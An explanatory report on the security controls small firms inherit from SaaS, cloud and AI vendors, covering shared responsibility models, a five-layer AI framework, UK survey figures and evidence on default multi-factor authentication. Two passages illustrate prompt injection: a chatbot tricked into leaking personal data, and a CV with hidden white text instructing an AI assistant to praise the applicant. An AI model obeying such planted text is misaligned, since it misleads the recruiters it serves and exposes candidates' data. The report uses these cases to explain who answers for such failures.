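# Safety controls that small firms inherit from vendor platforms and cannot audit

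## What small firms inherit from platforms and why they cannot check it

Small firms run much of their business on rented software, including their customer database, accounts, email and, increasingly, an AI assistant that works across all of them. The vendor also designs most of the software's security and safety features. Firms get these features with the software, but have little say in how they operate and little chance to find out whether they work.

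A hypothetical recruitment agency with 15 staff rents a customer database that holds CVs, salary histories and passport scans for several thousand candidates. It also rents an AI assistant that drafts job adverts and summarises CVs, and pays an outside IT company a monthly fee to look after its laptops and accounts.

The agency built almost none of the safeguards it depends on. The database vendor encrypts the stored records, keeps backups, patches the servers, runs the login system and separates the agency's records from other customers'. The AI vendor supplies the guardrails, which are filters and limits that block some inputs, outputs or actions, and sets the terms on whether CVs that staff paste in can be used as training data. The IT company installs updates, watches for alerts and holds the administrator passwords, so an attacker who breaks into the IT company could quickly get into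 the agency's systems too.

Each of these is an inherited control, a safeguard that a firm relies on but another organisation designs and runs. The platform provider, or vendor, is the company that runs the cloud, software or AI service. The agency is the deployer, the firm that uses a rented system in its own business, with its own customers or staff. Its database is software as a service (SaaS), a finished application that the vendor runs and customers use over the internet. The agency is a tenant in that application, with a separate area for its own data and settings on a platform that many customers share. A small firm has fewer than 50 employees, and a micro business fewer than ten.

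### Where the idea of an inherited control comes from

The term *control inheritance* comes from US government security standards, most of which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes. NIST's glossary uses it for a system protected by controls that another body, inside or outside the organisation, develops, assesses and monitors. The glossary defines a *common control* as one that several systems inherit. The current wording of that definition comes from a 2016 circular of the White House budget office.

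The case for sharing controls is largely financial. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies must use, says that many systems can split the cost of building and assessing one control. It also warns that a shared control can become a single point of failure, and that whoever inherits a control "cannot assume" that it addresses their own risk just because it has the right label. Many controls in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to set. One requires enough storage to keep activity logs for a retention period, but doesn't specify the period. A vendor that keeps logs for 30 days and a vendor that keeps them for a year can both meet this requirement. If a recruitment agency discovers in June that somebody copied its candidate list in January, only the second vendor will still have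 the logs from January.

Government agencies assign people to oversee inherited controls. NIST's *common control provider* is the official responsible for developing, assessing and monitoring the shared controls. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, assessors check whether the controls work as intended, an official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring continues after that. The recruitment agency inherits controls in much the same way, but nobody does any of these jobs for it.

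Inheriting controls from a vendor can still be a reasonable choice. An agency that ran its own database on an office server would presumably handle patching, backups and encryption worse than a competent vendor does. But the agency has no good way to tell a competent vendor from a careless one.

### Four reasons the agency cannot audit its vendors

The most obvious obstacle is access. The agency sees a login page and a settings menu, while the vendor holds the encryption keys, the server logs and the code that separates one customer's data from another's. HubSpot, which sells customer databases, makes the customer responsible in its data processing agreement for "independently determining" whether the security meets the customer's legal obligations. Under the same agreement, the customer exercises its audit rights through paperwork, so it has to judge the security mostly from documents that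 HubSpot provides. These include HubSpot's SOC 2 report (an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls, which the vendor commissions and pays for) and summaries of tests in which outside specialists try to break in. HubSpot also answers reasonable written questions, normally once a calendar year.

Vendors have a decent argument for restricting security testing by customers. Customers share a platform, so one who probes it for weaknesses might reach other customers' data, and thousands probing at once would also be a hazard. Even with access to one vendor, a small firm could not check everything it relies on. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, notes in its guidance for small businesses that SaaS products with AI features typically depend on further companies for infrastructure, models and data handling. A weakness at any of these companies can affect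 the small firm, which may never have heard of them.

Small firms also often lack the leverage to demand better access as a condition of buying. Business Law Today's *SaaS Agreements* (2021) reports that many cloud providers insist on a non-negotiable template contract, and that most will modify the application only for very large customers. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises a similar argument by a Professor Ntomp that small businesses often get standard forms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Ernst & Young carried out a study, listed in the European Commission's *Studies on cloud computing contracts*, on the harm that "unfair and unbalanced" cloud contracts did to small and medium-sized firms in 2016 and 2017.

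A more hopeful contributor to the National Law Review argues that customers can often win meaningful changes to a vendor's standard terms. But success depends partly on the deal's size and strategic importance and on the customer's value to the vendor, and a 15-seat subscription ranks low on all three. The article's advice on audit rights concerns the vendor's right to audit the customer. Large software companies audit customers' use of their products to find extra fees to charge, and customers can sometimes negotiate a weaker clause.

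Limited expertise is a separate obstacle, which access to the vendor's systems would not remove. Someone still has to know what a well-run system looks like, which logs to ask for and which answers are evasive. The Australian guidance acknowledges that small businesses have limited resources and technical expertise, yet its checklist asks the owner to confirm having "verified" that the AI vendor is committed to security, for example because the vendor uses a recognised compliance framework. An office manager can check that the vendor's website lists a framework, but it is much harder to check that the vendor's staff routinely follow it.

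Finally, a proper audit would cost far too much relative to what the agency is buying. If the database costs £6,000 a year and a specialist charges £1,000 a day, one week of the specialist's time would cost five-sixths of the annual subscription. The audit would cover only one product at one moment, and the AI assistant and the IT company would still need auditing. If the specialist found a flaw in how the platform separates tenants and the vendor fixed it, most of the benefit would go to other tenants, who would have paid nothing. Each small customer has good reason to wait for somebody else to pay, so an audit that would be well worth its price to all the customers together may never happen.

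### What UK businesses report

The best recent numbers on how firms behave come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the business population. It also held 44 longer interviews with participating organisations, including charities. The survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. It defines small firms as those with 10 to 49 employees, which includes the recruitment agency.

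| Size of business | Formally reviews risks from immediate suppliers | Reviews risks from the wider supply chain | Has an external cyber security provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 12% | 5% | 44% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 22% | 10% | 64% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 30% | 13% | 70% |
| Large (250 or more) | 48% | 24% | 42% |

The figures for supplier reviews are probably too high for firms of all sizes. Firms report their own reviews, and the interviews suggest that a "review" can mean sending a questionnaire or looking for a certificate. The share of small firms that have ever tested a supplier's control must be well below 22%. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that larger firms may review more because their supply chains are more complex, so a lack of means need not explain the whole gap between small and large firms. The large-firm figures also come from only 155 businesses.

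Medium-sized firms are the most likely to use outside security providers. Large firms use them less, presumably because they can afford their own specialists. Among micro businesses, use rose from 39% to 44% in a year. This may well improve their security, but it also means that more of them depend on another company whose work they cannot easily judge.

Thirty-one percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had practices in place to manage AI's security risks, which is about 7% of all businesses, and another 31% had no plans for any such practices. The share with practices could be higher among actual users, since the group includes firms that had not yet started using AI. The fieldwork is a year old, which is a long time in AI adoption.

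When asked what part security plays in choosing new software, 38% of businesses answered that it is not a major concern because they buy from established companies. Only 22% said they consider it to a large extent. Some reliance on a vendor's name is reasonable, since a well-known vendor has more to lose from a scandal. But a vendor's reputation reflects the failures that became public, and is little evidence about any particular control.

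The people who gave these answers were rarely specialists. In micro businesses, 3% of those most responsible for cyber security had an IT role. In small businesses, the most common job title was general or office manager, at 26%. The chief executive of one small business told interviewers that the IT provider was the place to go for help because it "has the final say in control". The proprietor of a micro business had asked their grandchildren, whose advice went "too deep". A few organisations assumed, without being certain, that their data was encrypted, particularly data stored in a supplier's system.

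Noticing a problem does not always help either. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business bought a new customer database that did not support multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The interviewee raised the gap during the rollout, but the firm adopted the product anyway.

For many owners, paying little attention to all this may be rational. Among micro and small businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. An owner would have little reason to spend £5,000 a year on audits to avoid losses of that size. But these figures cover only the firm's own costs from incidents it noticed. If the recruitment agency's database leaks, much of the harm falls on candidates whose passport scans end up for sale, and that harm does not appear in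 the agency's accounts.

### Why large customers face a milder version

Large companies rent from many of the same vendors and cannot inspect their data centres at will either. Just under half of large businesses review their immediate suppliers. But large companies have more ways to work around the problem, because they employ people who can understand a technical report and they buy enough to influence a vendor. In the UK survey, 41% of large businesses required suppliers to hold some certification, compared with 11% of businesses overall. One large real estate firm had begun to require new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK government-backed certificate that involves an outside technical assessment.

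Regulation can also give customers leverage. HubSpot's *DORA Addendum* (2025) applies to paying customers covered by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law for the financial sector. It gives them a right to "access, inspect and audit" that the ordinary agreement does not spell out in the same way. The customer must first consider whether existing reports are enough, then give 60 days' notice, finish within three business days, and reimburse all of HubSpot's reasonable costs. Audits are limited to one every 12 months, though regulators can require more. The servers are not on HubSpot's premises, because it rents hosting from Amazon's cloud business, and it promises only "reasonable efforts" to secure similar audit rights there.

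The right applies only to regulated financial firms, regardless of size. A bank can use it, but a financial adviser with eight staff, even if the law covers it, lacks the expertise and money to do so.

Small firms benefit when a platform's larger customers audit it. If all customers run the same code and a bank's auditors find a flaw, the vendor's repair also fixes it for a small recruitment agency. The size of the benefit depends on whether the large customers use the same features and care about the same failures.

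### A test for inherited controls

Since the agency cannot audit, three questions help identify what could substitute for an audit. They do not come from any standard or statute, but they provide a common basis for assessing very different kinds of control.

1. Does the control work without action by the firm?
2. Can anyone independent of the vendor see it fail?
3. Does the vendor bear a loss when it fails?

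It matters whether a control requires the customer to act, because a firm without specialists will miss settings, and vendors' shared responsibility models, their published statements of who does what, leave some of the work to the customer. It also matters whether someone independent of the vendor can see failures. That observer need not be the agency. A security researcher, a regulator or a bigger customer will do, provided that the failure becomes known or the vendor has to repair it. A vendor that must pay refunds, damages or fines when a control fails has a reason to maintain it even if no customer can inspect it. Lost business is a weaker incentive, because customers seldom leave over a failure they never hear about.

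When nobody independent checks a control and the vendor is not financially liable if it fails, the firm is relying only on the vendor's word. The control may work perfectly for years, but the firm has no evidence that would show whether it does.

Two controls in the agency's database differ in whether the agency must turn them on and how easily people outside the vendor can check them. The separation between tenants needs no action from the agency, but outsiders would struggle to detect a failure until one customer saw another's candidates. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) may do nothing until someone at the agency switches it on, but any member of staff can see whether the login page asks for a second proof of identity. The vendor's liability for either failure depends on the contract and the law.

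## How cloud and AI providers divide duties with customers

Cloud companies describe the split between their duties and their customers' in broadly similar terms. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning the data it stores there and how it sets up the services it uses.

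The division of duties depends on what the customer rents. A firm that rents infrastructure gets little more than virtual servers, storage and network connections. If the recruitment agency rented a virtual server from Amazon and ran its candidate database on it, Amazon would guard the building and maintain the physical machine, but the agency would have to update the operating system, patch the database program and configure the firewall. With a rented development platform, the vendor also maintains the operating system, but the customer still writes the application and has to keep its code secure. With SaaS, the vendor maintains the application too.

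The table follows *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency. Individual products can differ from it, and SaaS products vary the most.

| Duty | Rented infrastructure | Rented development platform | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Operating system | Customer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Vendor |
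| Settings in the customer's tenant | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer is responsible for its settings, accounts and data whichever service it rents. This makes some sense because the vendor has no way of knowing when, for example, a recruiter resigns from an agency, so someone at the agency has to close the account.

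Customers bear the consequences of their own mistakes. NSA describes cloud platforms as automated systems that "do what they're told", with no human oversight on the vendor's side, and says vendors are not responsible for detecting when someone exploits a customer's mistake. If a recruiter accidentally shares a folder of passport scans with anyone who has the link, the platform will share it. Under this division of duties, nobody at the vendor has to notice that strangers are downloading the scans.

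AWS gives patching as an example of a shared control. AWS patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system and applications. The word "shared" can mislead because neither side does the other's patching.

There is often a second split that the agency never sees. HubSpot is an Amazon hosting customer, so it has its own duties under Amazon's model, and a firm that uses HubSpot depends on it to carry them out.

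### Duties that depend on the product

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote a version of the model for individuals and small businesses. It lists duties that generally stay with the customer, such as controlling who can access data, using trusted devices and being ready to act on security alerts. It also lists duties that may fall to the customer depending on the product, including MFA, configuration, logging and backups.

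Its example is a file that the customer deletes by accident, or that a criminal deletes after getting into the account. Whether the file can be recovered depends on the backups. The vendor may make them automatically, offer them as an extra that the customer has to set up and pay for, or not make them at all. Backups may also run too rarely, leave out important data, or be stored where the same criminal can delete them. An owner who has never asked about backups will find out whether the file can be recovered only after it is gone.

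The division of duties after a break-in is also unclear. Google Cloud says these duties "aren't easily defined", because many incidents require the vendor and customer to work closely together, while others start with a stolen password or a bad setting on the customer's side.

The Australian advice is to read the vendor's published division of responsibilities for every service, to consider another vendor if there isn't one, and to prefer services where the vendor takes on most of the responsibilities. The agency has already followed the last recommendation by choosing SaaS. It would still have several documents to read, and NSA warns that later service updates can sometimes weaken security.

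### Five layers for AI systems

An AI product can involve more companies than a two-party model covers. The company that sells the agency its CV assistant may rent the underlying model from a second company and servers from a third. In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which divides an AI system into five layers. The last column below lists the customer's responsibilities when it rents a finished AI application, as the agency does.

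| Layer | What it covers | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Regulation, company policy and everyday use | Governance, staff training, rules on acceptable use |
| AI Information | The data and who may use it | Data classification, privacy policies |
| AI Application | The product around the model | Configuration, business rules, workflows |
| AI Platform | The services and servers that run the model | Usage limits, and choice of model if the vendor offers one |
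| AI Model Provider | The model and its training data | Nothing |

CoSAI places eight "personas" (types of actor) across these layers. Five supply the parts: the model provider, the data provider, the company that serves the model's answers, the platform provider, and the provider of tools for building AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A sixth, the application developer, builds the product. The other two are the people who govern the system and the people who use it. At the agency, the office manager would probably do both.

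A small firm can also become an application developer without noticing. CoSAI's definition includes companies that only lightly customise somebody else's model, for example by writing its instructions. If the agency wrote the instructions for a chatbot on its own website, it could be accountable for the guardrails as well.

CoSAI's central rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per component". CoSAI wants to prevent a common dispute after incidents, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model's limits.

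It illustrates the rule with a customer-facing chatbot that leaks personal data. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding the model text that it follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The chatbot's guardrails fail to stop it, and the chatbot reveals personal details from a connected database. CoSAI divides the duties as follows:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and for documenting known weaknesses.
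- The cloud or AI platform provider is accountable for infrastructure protections that contain the damage, such as isolating each tenant's processes.
- The application developer is accountable for guardrails, for checking inputs, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access, and maintaining procedures for responding to incidents.

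This division of duties is more useful than a two-party model because each company can at least see which repair it is responsible for. But four parties are still accountable for a single leak, and two of their duties are very similar. The developer has to build access controls that keep the chatbot away from personal data, and the deployer has to define which data the chatbot may access. If the agency, as deployer, left the chatbot's access at the developer's settings, the agency and the developer could plausibly blame each other.

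CoSAI's own tables also fit poorly with the one-party rule. They distinguish the "accountable" party, which in ordinary management usage answers for the result, from the "responsible" party, which does the work. For an application's safety systems, the developer is accountable and the deploying organisation is responsible. Taken literally, this would require the agency to work on guardrails inside a product it cannot open. A separate table for finished AI applications assigns safety systems to the provider, which makes more sense. For the most autonomous agents, which are the hardest to supervise, CoSAI drops the one-party rule and has the agent provider and the developer share accountability.

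For finished applications, another CoSAI table makes the customer accountable for the state of what users type or paste in, and the application developer accountable for documents that the system retrieves by itself. Suppose a candidate's CV contains an instruction, hidden in white text, for the AI assistant to praise the applicant. The agency is accountable for the hidden text if a recruiter pastes the CV into the assistant, but the vendor is accountable if the assistant fetches the same CV from the database.

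A simpler scheme would not help the agency much. Writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the compliance specialist ShanShan Pa compares the model maker to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to the driver. Under this scheme, the customer has to control what goes into the system and check what comes out, including for accuracy and discrimination. But if a recruiter has to reread every CV to check its summary, the summaries are of little use.

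### Who wrote the AI framework, and whether it binds anyone

Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson share equal credit for writing the framework. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) lists contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and others, and adds that the views are not necessarily those of all its members. Every company on that list sells technology. It makes sense to include vendors because they know these systems best, but CoSAI names no small-business association that might have asked how a firm of 15 people would carry out its share of the duties.

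The implementation plan does not seem to have been written with such a firm in mind. It calls for a 30-day assessment, followed by 90 days of implementation and 12 months of "operational maturity". Responsibility tables are supposed to be added to vendor contracts during this time. The template for a governance committee has an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. If six different people filled these roles, they would make up 40% of the agency's staff.

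The framework is not binding. OASIS classes it as a "non-standards track" document, and CoSAI leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy. The framework recommends that organisations write consequences into their vendor contracts, which is sound advice for firms that can negotiate them.

### The recruitment agency's share

The next table applies these divisions to the agency's rented database and AI assistant. "Unclear" means the answer depends on the product, the subscription, or how someone reads the framework. The last column is a judgement about an agency whose most technical employee is the office manager.

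| Duty | Who holds it | Does it need skills the agency lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the database software and its servers | Vendor | Not the agency's job |
| Keep the agency's records apart from other tenants' | Vendor | Not the agency's job |
| Close the accounts of staff who leave | Agency | No |
| Set who can view, share and export candidate records | Agency | Yes |
| Limit which records the AI assistant can read | Agency | Yes |
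| Catch hidden instructions in a CV | Unclear | Yes |
| Back up records and test that they can be restored | Unclear | Yes |
| Notice and investigate a stolen staff login | Unclear | Yes |

The agency certainly has three duties and may have three more. It lacks the skills for five of the six. An office manager can handle the sixth, closing old accounts, by working through a list of people who have left, without understanding how the login system works.

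For both of the difficult duties that clearly belong to the agency, it is easy to decide what the rule should be but hard to implement it. Everybody in the office knows that a temporary receptionist shouldn't be able to download passport scans, but someone has to turn that into the right combination of user roles, sharing rules and export permissions, and may get no sign of having made a mistake.

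The agency could pay its IT company to take on some of this work, but the current fee covers only laptops and accounts. A model that divides duties between a vendor and a customer also doesn't assign any to a third company that configures the vendor's platform for the customer. Unless the agency and the IT company agree on who checks the database settings, each may assume that the other does.

### Firms that think the vendor has it covered

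There is some research on whether smaller firms understand how duties are split. The main source is *Unaware, unfunded, untrained and unsupported* (Rombaldo Junior, Becker and Johnson, 2023), a systematic review whose current version covers work published between 2017 and 2024. The review selected 132 studies of cyber security in small and medium-sized firms from 1,090 search results. Fourteen of these studies discussed cloud or managed services, and only six reported their own findings on the subject.

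Firms in several of the studies thought they faced fewer risks in the cloud because the provider handled them. Alahmari and Duncan suggested in two studies that firms believed this because they misunderstood the shared responsibility model and could not see the new risks that came with outsourcing.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of 21 interviews in the UK, 20 in Saudi Arabia, two Hungarian case studies and a literature review. These show that some firms make the mistake, but not what proportion do. The NSA also writes that customers "often incorrectly assume" that the provider covers more than it does, but gives no figures.

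The wider research has the same weakness. Rombaldo Junior and colleagues found that about 40% of the studies reporting a sample size had fewer than 25 participants. Of 102 studies that used surveys or interviews, only 19 reported a response rate, which was typically under 3%. The reviewers suspect that firms that volunteer may be more interested in security than others. If so, the misunderstanding could be more common among firms that never answer. The studies also defined small and medium-sized firms differently, some including firms with up to 500 employees, so the results do not describe a 15-person agency particularly well.

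The firms were also partly right, because a SaaS vendor does take over most of the technical work, and one study in the review linked the move to the cloud with fewer and shorter outages. They were wrong to extend that confidence to the few duties that remain with the customer, which a login page does not list.

### Control over a setting and the ability to manage it

The main criticism of shared responsibility is that it makes whoever can change a setting responsible for it, whether or not they have the skill to manage it. IASME, the company that runs the UK's Cyber Essentials certification scheme, says that configuring cloud settings is the same task for a micro business as for a large enterprise, and that expert guidance "may be a necessity". A bank can give that task to a team of specialists, while a small agency may have to give it to its office manager.

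*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes an anonymous defence of the allocation for AI systems from someone with experience on the deployer's side. This person argues that the deployer should carry the main responsibility for privacy and security because it has the direct relationship with users and can reduce their exposure through steps such as choosing the vendor, choosing the terms and drafting the data processing agreement. The argument works well for a company with a legal department. The agency can choose between vendors, but it will sign whatever agreement the vendor has drafted.

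The controls a customer can set are also of little use without information about the system. According to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), primary accountability passes from provider to deployer when a system goes into use, but the deployer typically cannot see the development decisions on which that accountability depends.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for an account holder on somebody else's platform, proposes a different rule. Whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk would be responsible for it. These criteria can point to different parties. The agency controls its sharing settings, but the vendor can redesign a confusing menu and monitor which settings thousands of customers get wrong. The paper suggests holding the platform responsible for negligence in basic login and interface security, and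 the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. It offers this allocation as a principle, since its economic model does not produce a single liability rule. The allocation still seems fairer, because an office manager who clicks through a clear warning is more to blame than one who never saw any warning.

Vendors can reply that they do not know what a customer means to publish. Google Cloud tells customers that they are the experts on their own security requirements and confidential data, and this is true of the agency. It wants its job adverts public and its candidates' CVs private, except when it sends a shortlist to a client. A vendor that blocked all outside sharing of CVs would stop the agency from doing its job. A vendor also cannot freely look through the files to work out what the customer intended. The NSA notes that many providers promise to access customers'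 resources only in specific circumstances, often with consent or notice. A firm that stores passport scans should want its provider to keep that promise.

Only the agency can decide who should see a CV, so the reply is convincing on that point. It is much weaker on the work that follows, because a vendor can, without reading any CVs, start every folder as private, describe the options in plain language, and warn a user that a new link will open 4,000 records to the public. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's description of a secure-by-default service already includes warnings about risky changes to default settings.

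Sometimes customers are responsible for a security control that the provider doesn't let them enforce. In 2024 intruders used stolen passwords to get into customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. Runtime's *The Snowflake breaches are exposing the limits of cloud security's shared-responsibility model* argued that Snowflake had done nothing wrong under that model, because securing access to accounts was the customers' duty. Yet until that July, users could turn on multi-factor authentication themselves, but Snowflake gave customers no way to require it.

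### Shared fate and shared destiny

Google Cloud is one of two vendors that have publicly moved away from the term "shared responsibility". It says the model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes", and calls its own approach "shared fate". It offers recommended settings, ready-made secure configurations and tools that look for problems. Many of the configurations are code for firms that build their own systems on Google's cloud, so the agency would have no use for them. Google also has an insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz, which it describes as still in preview. Customers can share data about their security with the insurers to get a quote, but despite the name "shared fate", any cover would come from an insurer rather than Google.

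Snowflake has made a similar change. When it announced its shared responsibility model, it cited a White House strategy that aimed to shift liability for insecure software towards vendors able to prevent harm. After the 2024 intrusions, Snowflake said it was moving to a "shared destiny model", in which it would "take a more proactive role" in helping customers secure their accounts. It planned more kinds of MFA, safer ways for programs to log in, and wider monitoring for suspicious behaviour. It also said it would block password-only sign-ins, starting in November 2025.

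These are substantial changes, and the last would remove a decision that many customers had got wrong. But the formal division of duties has changed less than the new name suggests. In June 2025 Snowflake still described the model as a way to help customers meet "their own security goals and responsibilities". The original announcement contains no offer to share a customer's losses, and it ends with a standard legal warning against relying on its forward-looking statements.

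## Protections switched on by default

A vendor can reduce the customer's share of the security work by making each setting safe from the start. A secure default is a protection that is on from the start and stays on unless the customer turns it off. Suppose the recruitment agency uses Microsoft 365 for email and documents. If MFA is off when the agency opens its account, the office manager has to know that it exists, find the setting and persuade 14 colleagues to use it. With MFA already on, nobody has to make that decision, and staff follow the instructions at their first login.

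Whether multifactor authentication (MFA) is on by default seems to affect its use more than price does. Microsoft reported in November 2023 that 0.7% of monthly users of its business login system used MFA in 2017. The company made MFA free for every business customer in 2018, but a year later the share was only 1.8%. In 2019 it began turning MFA on by default for new customers. The share then passed 25%, and by November 2023 it was just over 37%. Microsoft attributes part of that rise to changes in working habits during the pandemic, but more than half of all MFA use by then came through the default. The early figures are uncertain, because *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) gave about 9% as the most optimistic measurement.

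### How Microsoft's security defaults work

Microsoft calls its package "security defaults". It is part of Entra ID, the system that checks logins for Microsoft 365 and for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The package is free, and customers can turn it on or off but cannot adjust it. According to Microsoft's documentation, it does the following:

- Every user has to register for MFA, normally with a phone app.
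- Administrators have to give a second proof of identity every time they sign in.
- Other staff have to give one when Microsoft considers it necessary, based on factors such as location, device, role and task.
- Entra blocks older programs and mail protocols that cannot ask for a second proof. Otherwise an attacker with a password could use an old mail program to avoid MFA.
- Anyone who opens Azure's management tools has to use MFA.

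Weinert, who ran identity security at Microsoft, wrote that small businesses want the shortest path to working email and shared documents, and that they "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked".

The package needs almost nothing from the agency, so it suits a firm without specialists. The office manager can see login prompts appear, but when a recruiter signs in without one, the manager can't tell whether Microsoft correctly judged the login safe or missed an attack.

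Microsoft has tightened its login rules in steps since 2019.

| Date | Change | What a customer can do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Security defaults begin for new tenants | Turn them off |
| June 2022 | Rollout to older tenants begins | Delay for up to 14 days, or turn them off |
| November 2023 | Microsoft starts adding ready-made login policies for customers who need more flexibility | Edit the policies or turn them off |
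| October 2024 | MFA becomes compulsory on Azure's administration websites | Postpone to September 2025 |
| December 2024 | Staff in new tenants can no longer put off registering for MFA for 14 days | Turn security defaults off |
| October 2025 | MFA becomes compulsory for people who change Azure systems through other tools | Postpone to July 2026 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Microsoft stops sending login codes by text message and phone call | Buy delivery from a telecoms company |

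The December 2024 date comes from Gupta (2024), in *Update to security defaults*, though Microsoft's documentation dates the same change to July 2024.

Microsoft tells customers that "there's no way to opt out" of the compulsory rules, and it finished the rollout to Azure's main administration website in March 2025, according to *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* (2025). But the rules apply only to people who administer systems, so if the agency turned security defaults off and put nothing in their place, its recruiters could still open their email with only a password.

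### Microsoft's 80 percent figure

Weinert (2022) reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that security defaults covered more than 30 million organisations by May 2022, and that these organisations experienced 80 percent less compromise than "the overall tenant population".

Nobody assigned tenants to the two groups at random, so this was not a controlled experiment. Most of the covered tenants were new. Some were trial accounts, which presumably had few users and little worth stealing. Customers with complicated systems were more likely to turn the package off. Weinert also didn't say whether the figure counted compromises per user or per organisation, and an organisation with 5,000 users has far more accounts that could be compromised than one with five.

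Other differences could make the package look less effective than it is. The overall population included the covered tenants themselves and firms with stricter rules of their own, and both would narrow the gap. Weinert also noted that firms without security experts often have the most compromised accounts, and those firms are the most likely to leave a default unchanged. The true effect could be larger or smaller than 80 percent.

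In November 2023, Microsoft reported that the almost seven million tenants for which it had turned on security defaults in the previous year had 80 percent fewer compromises than tenants without them. This comparison was slightly better than its earlier one because the comparison group no longer included protected tenants, but the two groups could still differ in size, age and complexity. Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer figure. It rolled the defaults out to older tenants gradually, so if it had picked the order at random, it could have produced more convincing evidence by comparing tenants that already had them with similar ones still waiting.

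### How much MFA reduces the risk

The evidence on MFA itself is better. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login system that showed suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Microsoft can't just count break-ins, because a user who notices one may change the password without reporting it, and there are too many accounts to review by hand.

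The researchers used a method from epidemiology for estimating things people underreport, such as drug use. Specialists read the logs for a sample of suspicious sessions and counted the accounts that attackers had got into. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the total those confirmed cases represented, and scaled up the count accordingly.

| | Break-ins the specialists confirmed | Estimated share of all break-ins | Estimated total | Accounts compromised |
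|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 2.20% to 3.01% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 0.18% to 0.26% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The risk is 99.22% lower with MFA (1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071). If break-ins are independent, an agency with 15 average accounts would have about a 14% chance of at least one in those five months without MFA, and about a 0.1% chance with it.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers scaled up the confirmed cases. They multiplied the cases without MFA by about 466 and those with MFA by about 39, which widened the gap between the two groups from a factor of ten to a factor of more than 100. If attackers who get past MFA also tend to look like ordinary users, fewer of their sessions would reach the specialists, and the study would overstate MFA's protection.

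Meyer and colleagues looked at 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. Of these, 7,861 had multi-factor authentication (MFA) and had definitely been attacked with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attacks, so roughly 113 succeeded. The researchers call this a 98.56% reduction in risk, but it is MFA's success rate, because they give no results for similar accounts without MFA. The two figures would be nearly the same if a correct password alone would almost always have let the attacker in. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with 0.97% for notifications in Microsoft's phone app.

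All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login system they studied. The accounts with MFA were also not randomly selected, and firms that use it are probably more careful in other ways. But MFA would be worth having on by default even if the true reduction were well below 99%.

### Attacks that get past MFA

Attackers have had four years to adapt since Meyer and colleagues collected their data. In one common method, a fake login page passes the victim's password and code to the real page, and the attacker keeps the logged-in session. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* described attackers using this method in 2024, when 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA.

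Session theft, fake login pages and similar techniques made up less than 3% of attacks on accounts in early 2025, while password guessing made up more than 97%, according to a summary of Microsoft's data by the security company SOCRadar. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still estimated that MFA can block over 99% of attacks on accounts. But these are shares of attempts. Guessing passwords takes little effort and nearly always fails, so the other techniques could account for a much larger share of successful break-ins.

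Guessing rarely worked in a June 2026 campaign against customers of the security company Huntress. The company's *No (Bad) CAP* (2026) reports more than 81 million login attempts in two weeks. The attackers got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, about one account for every million attempts.

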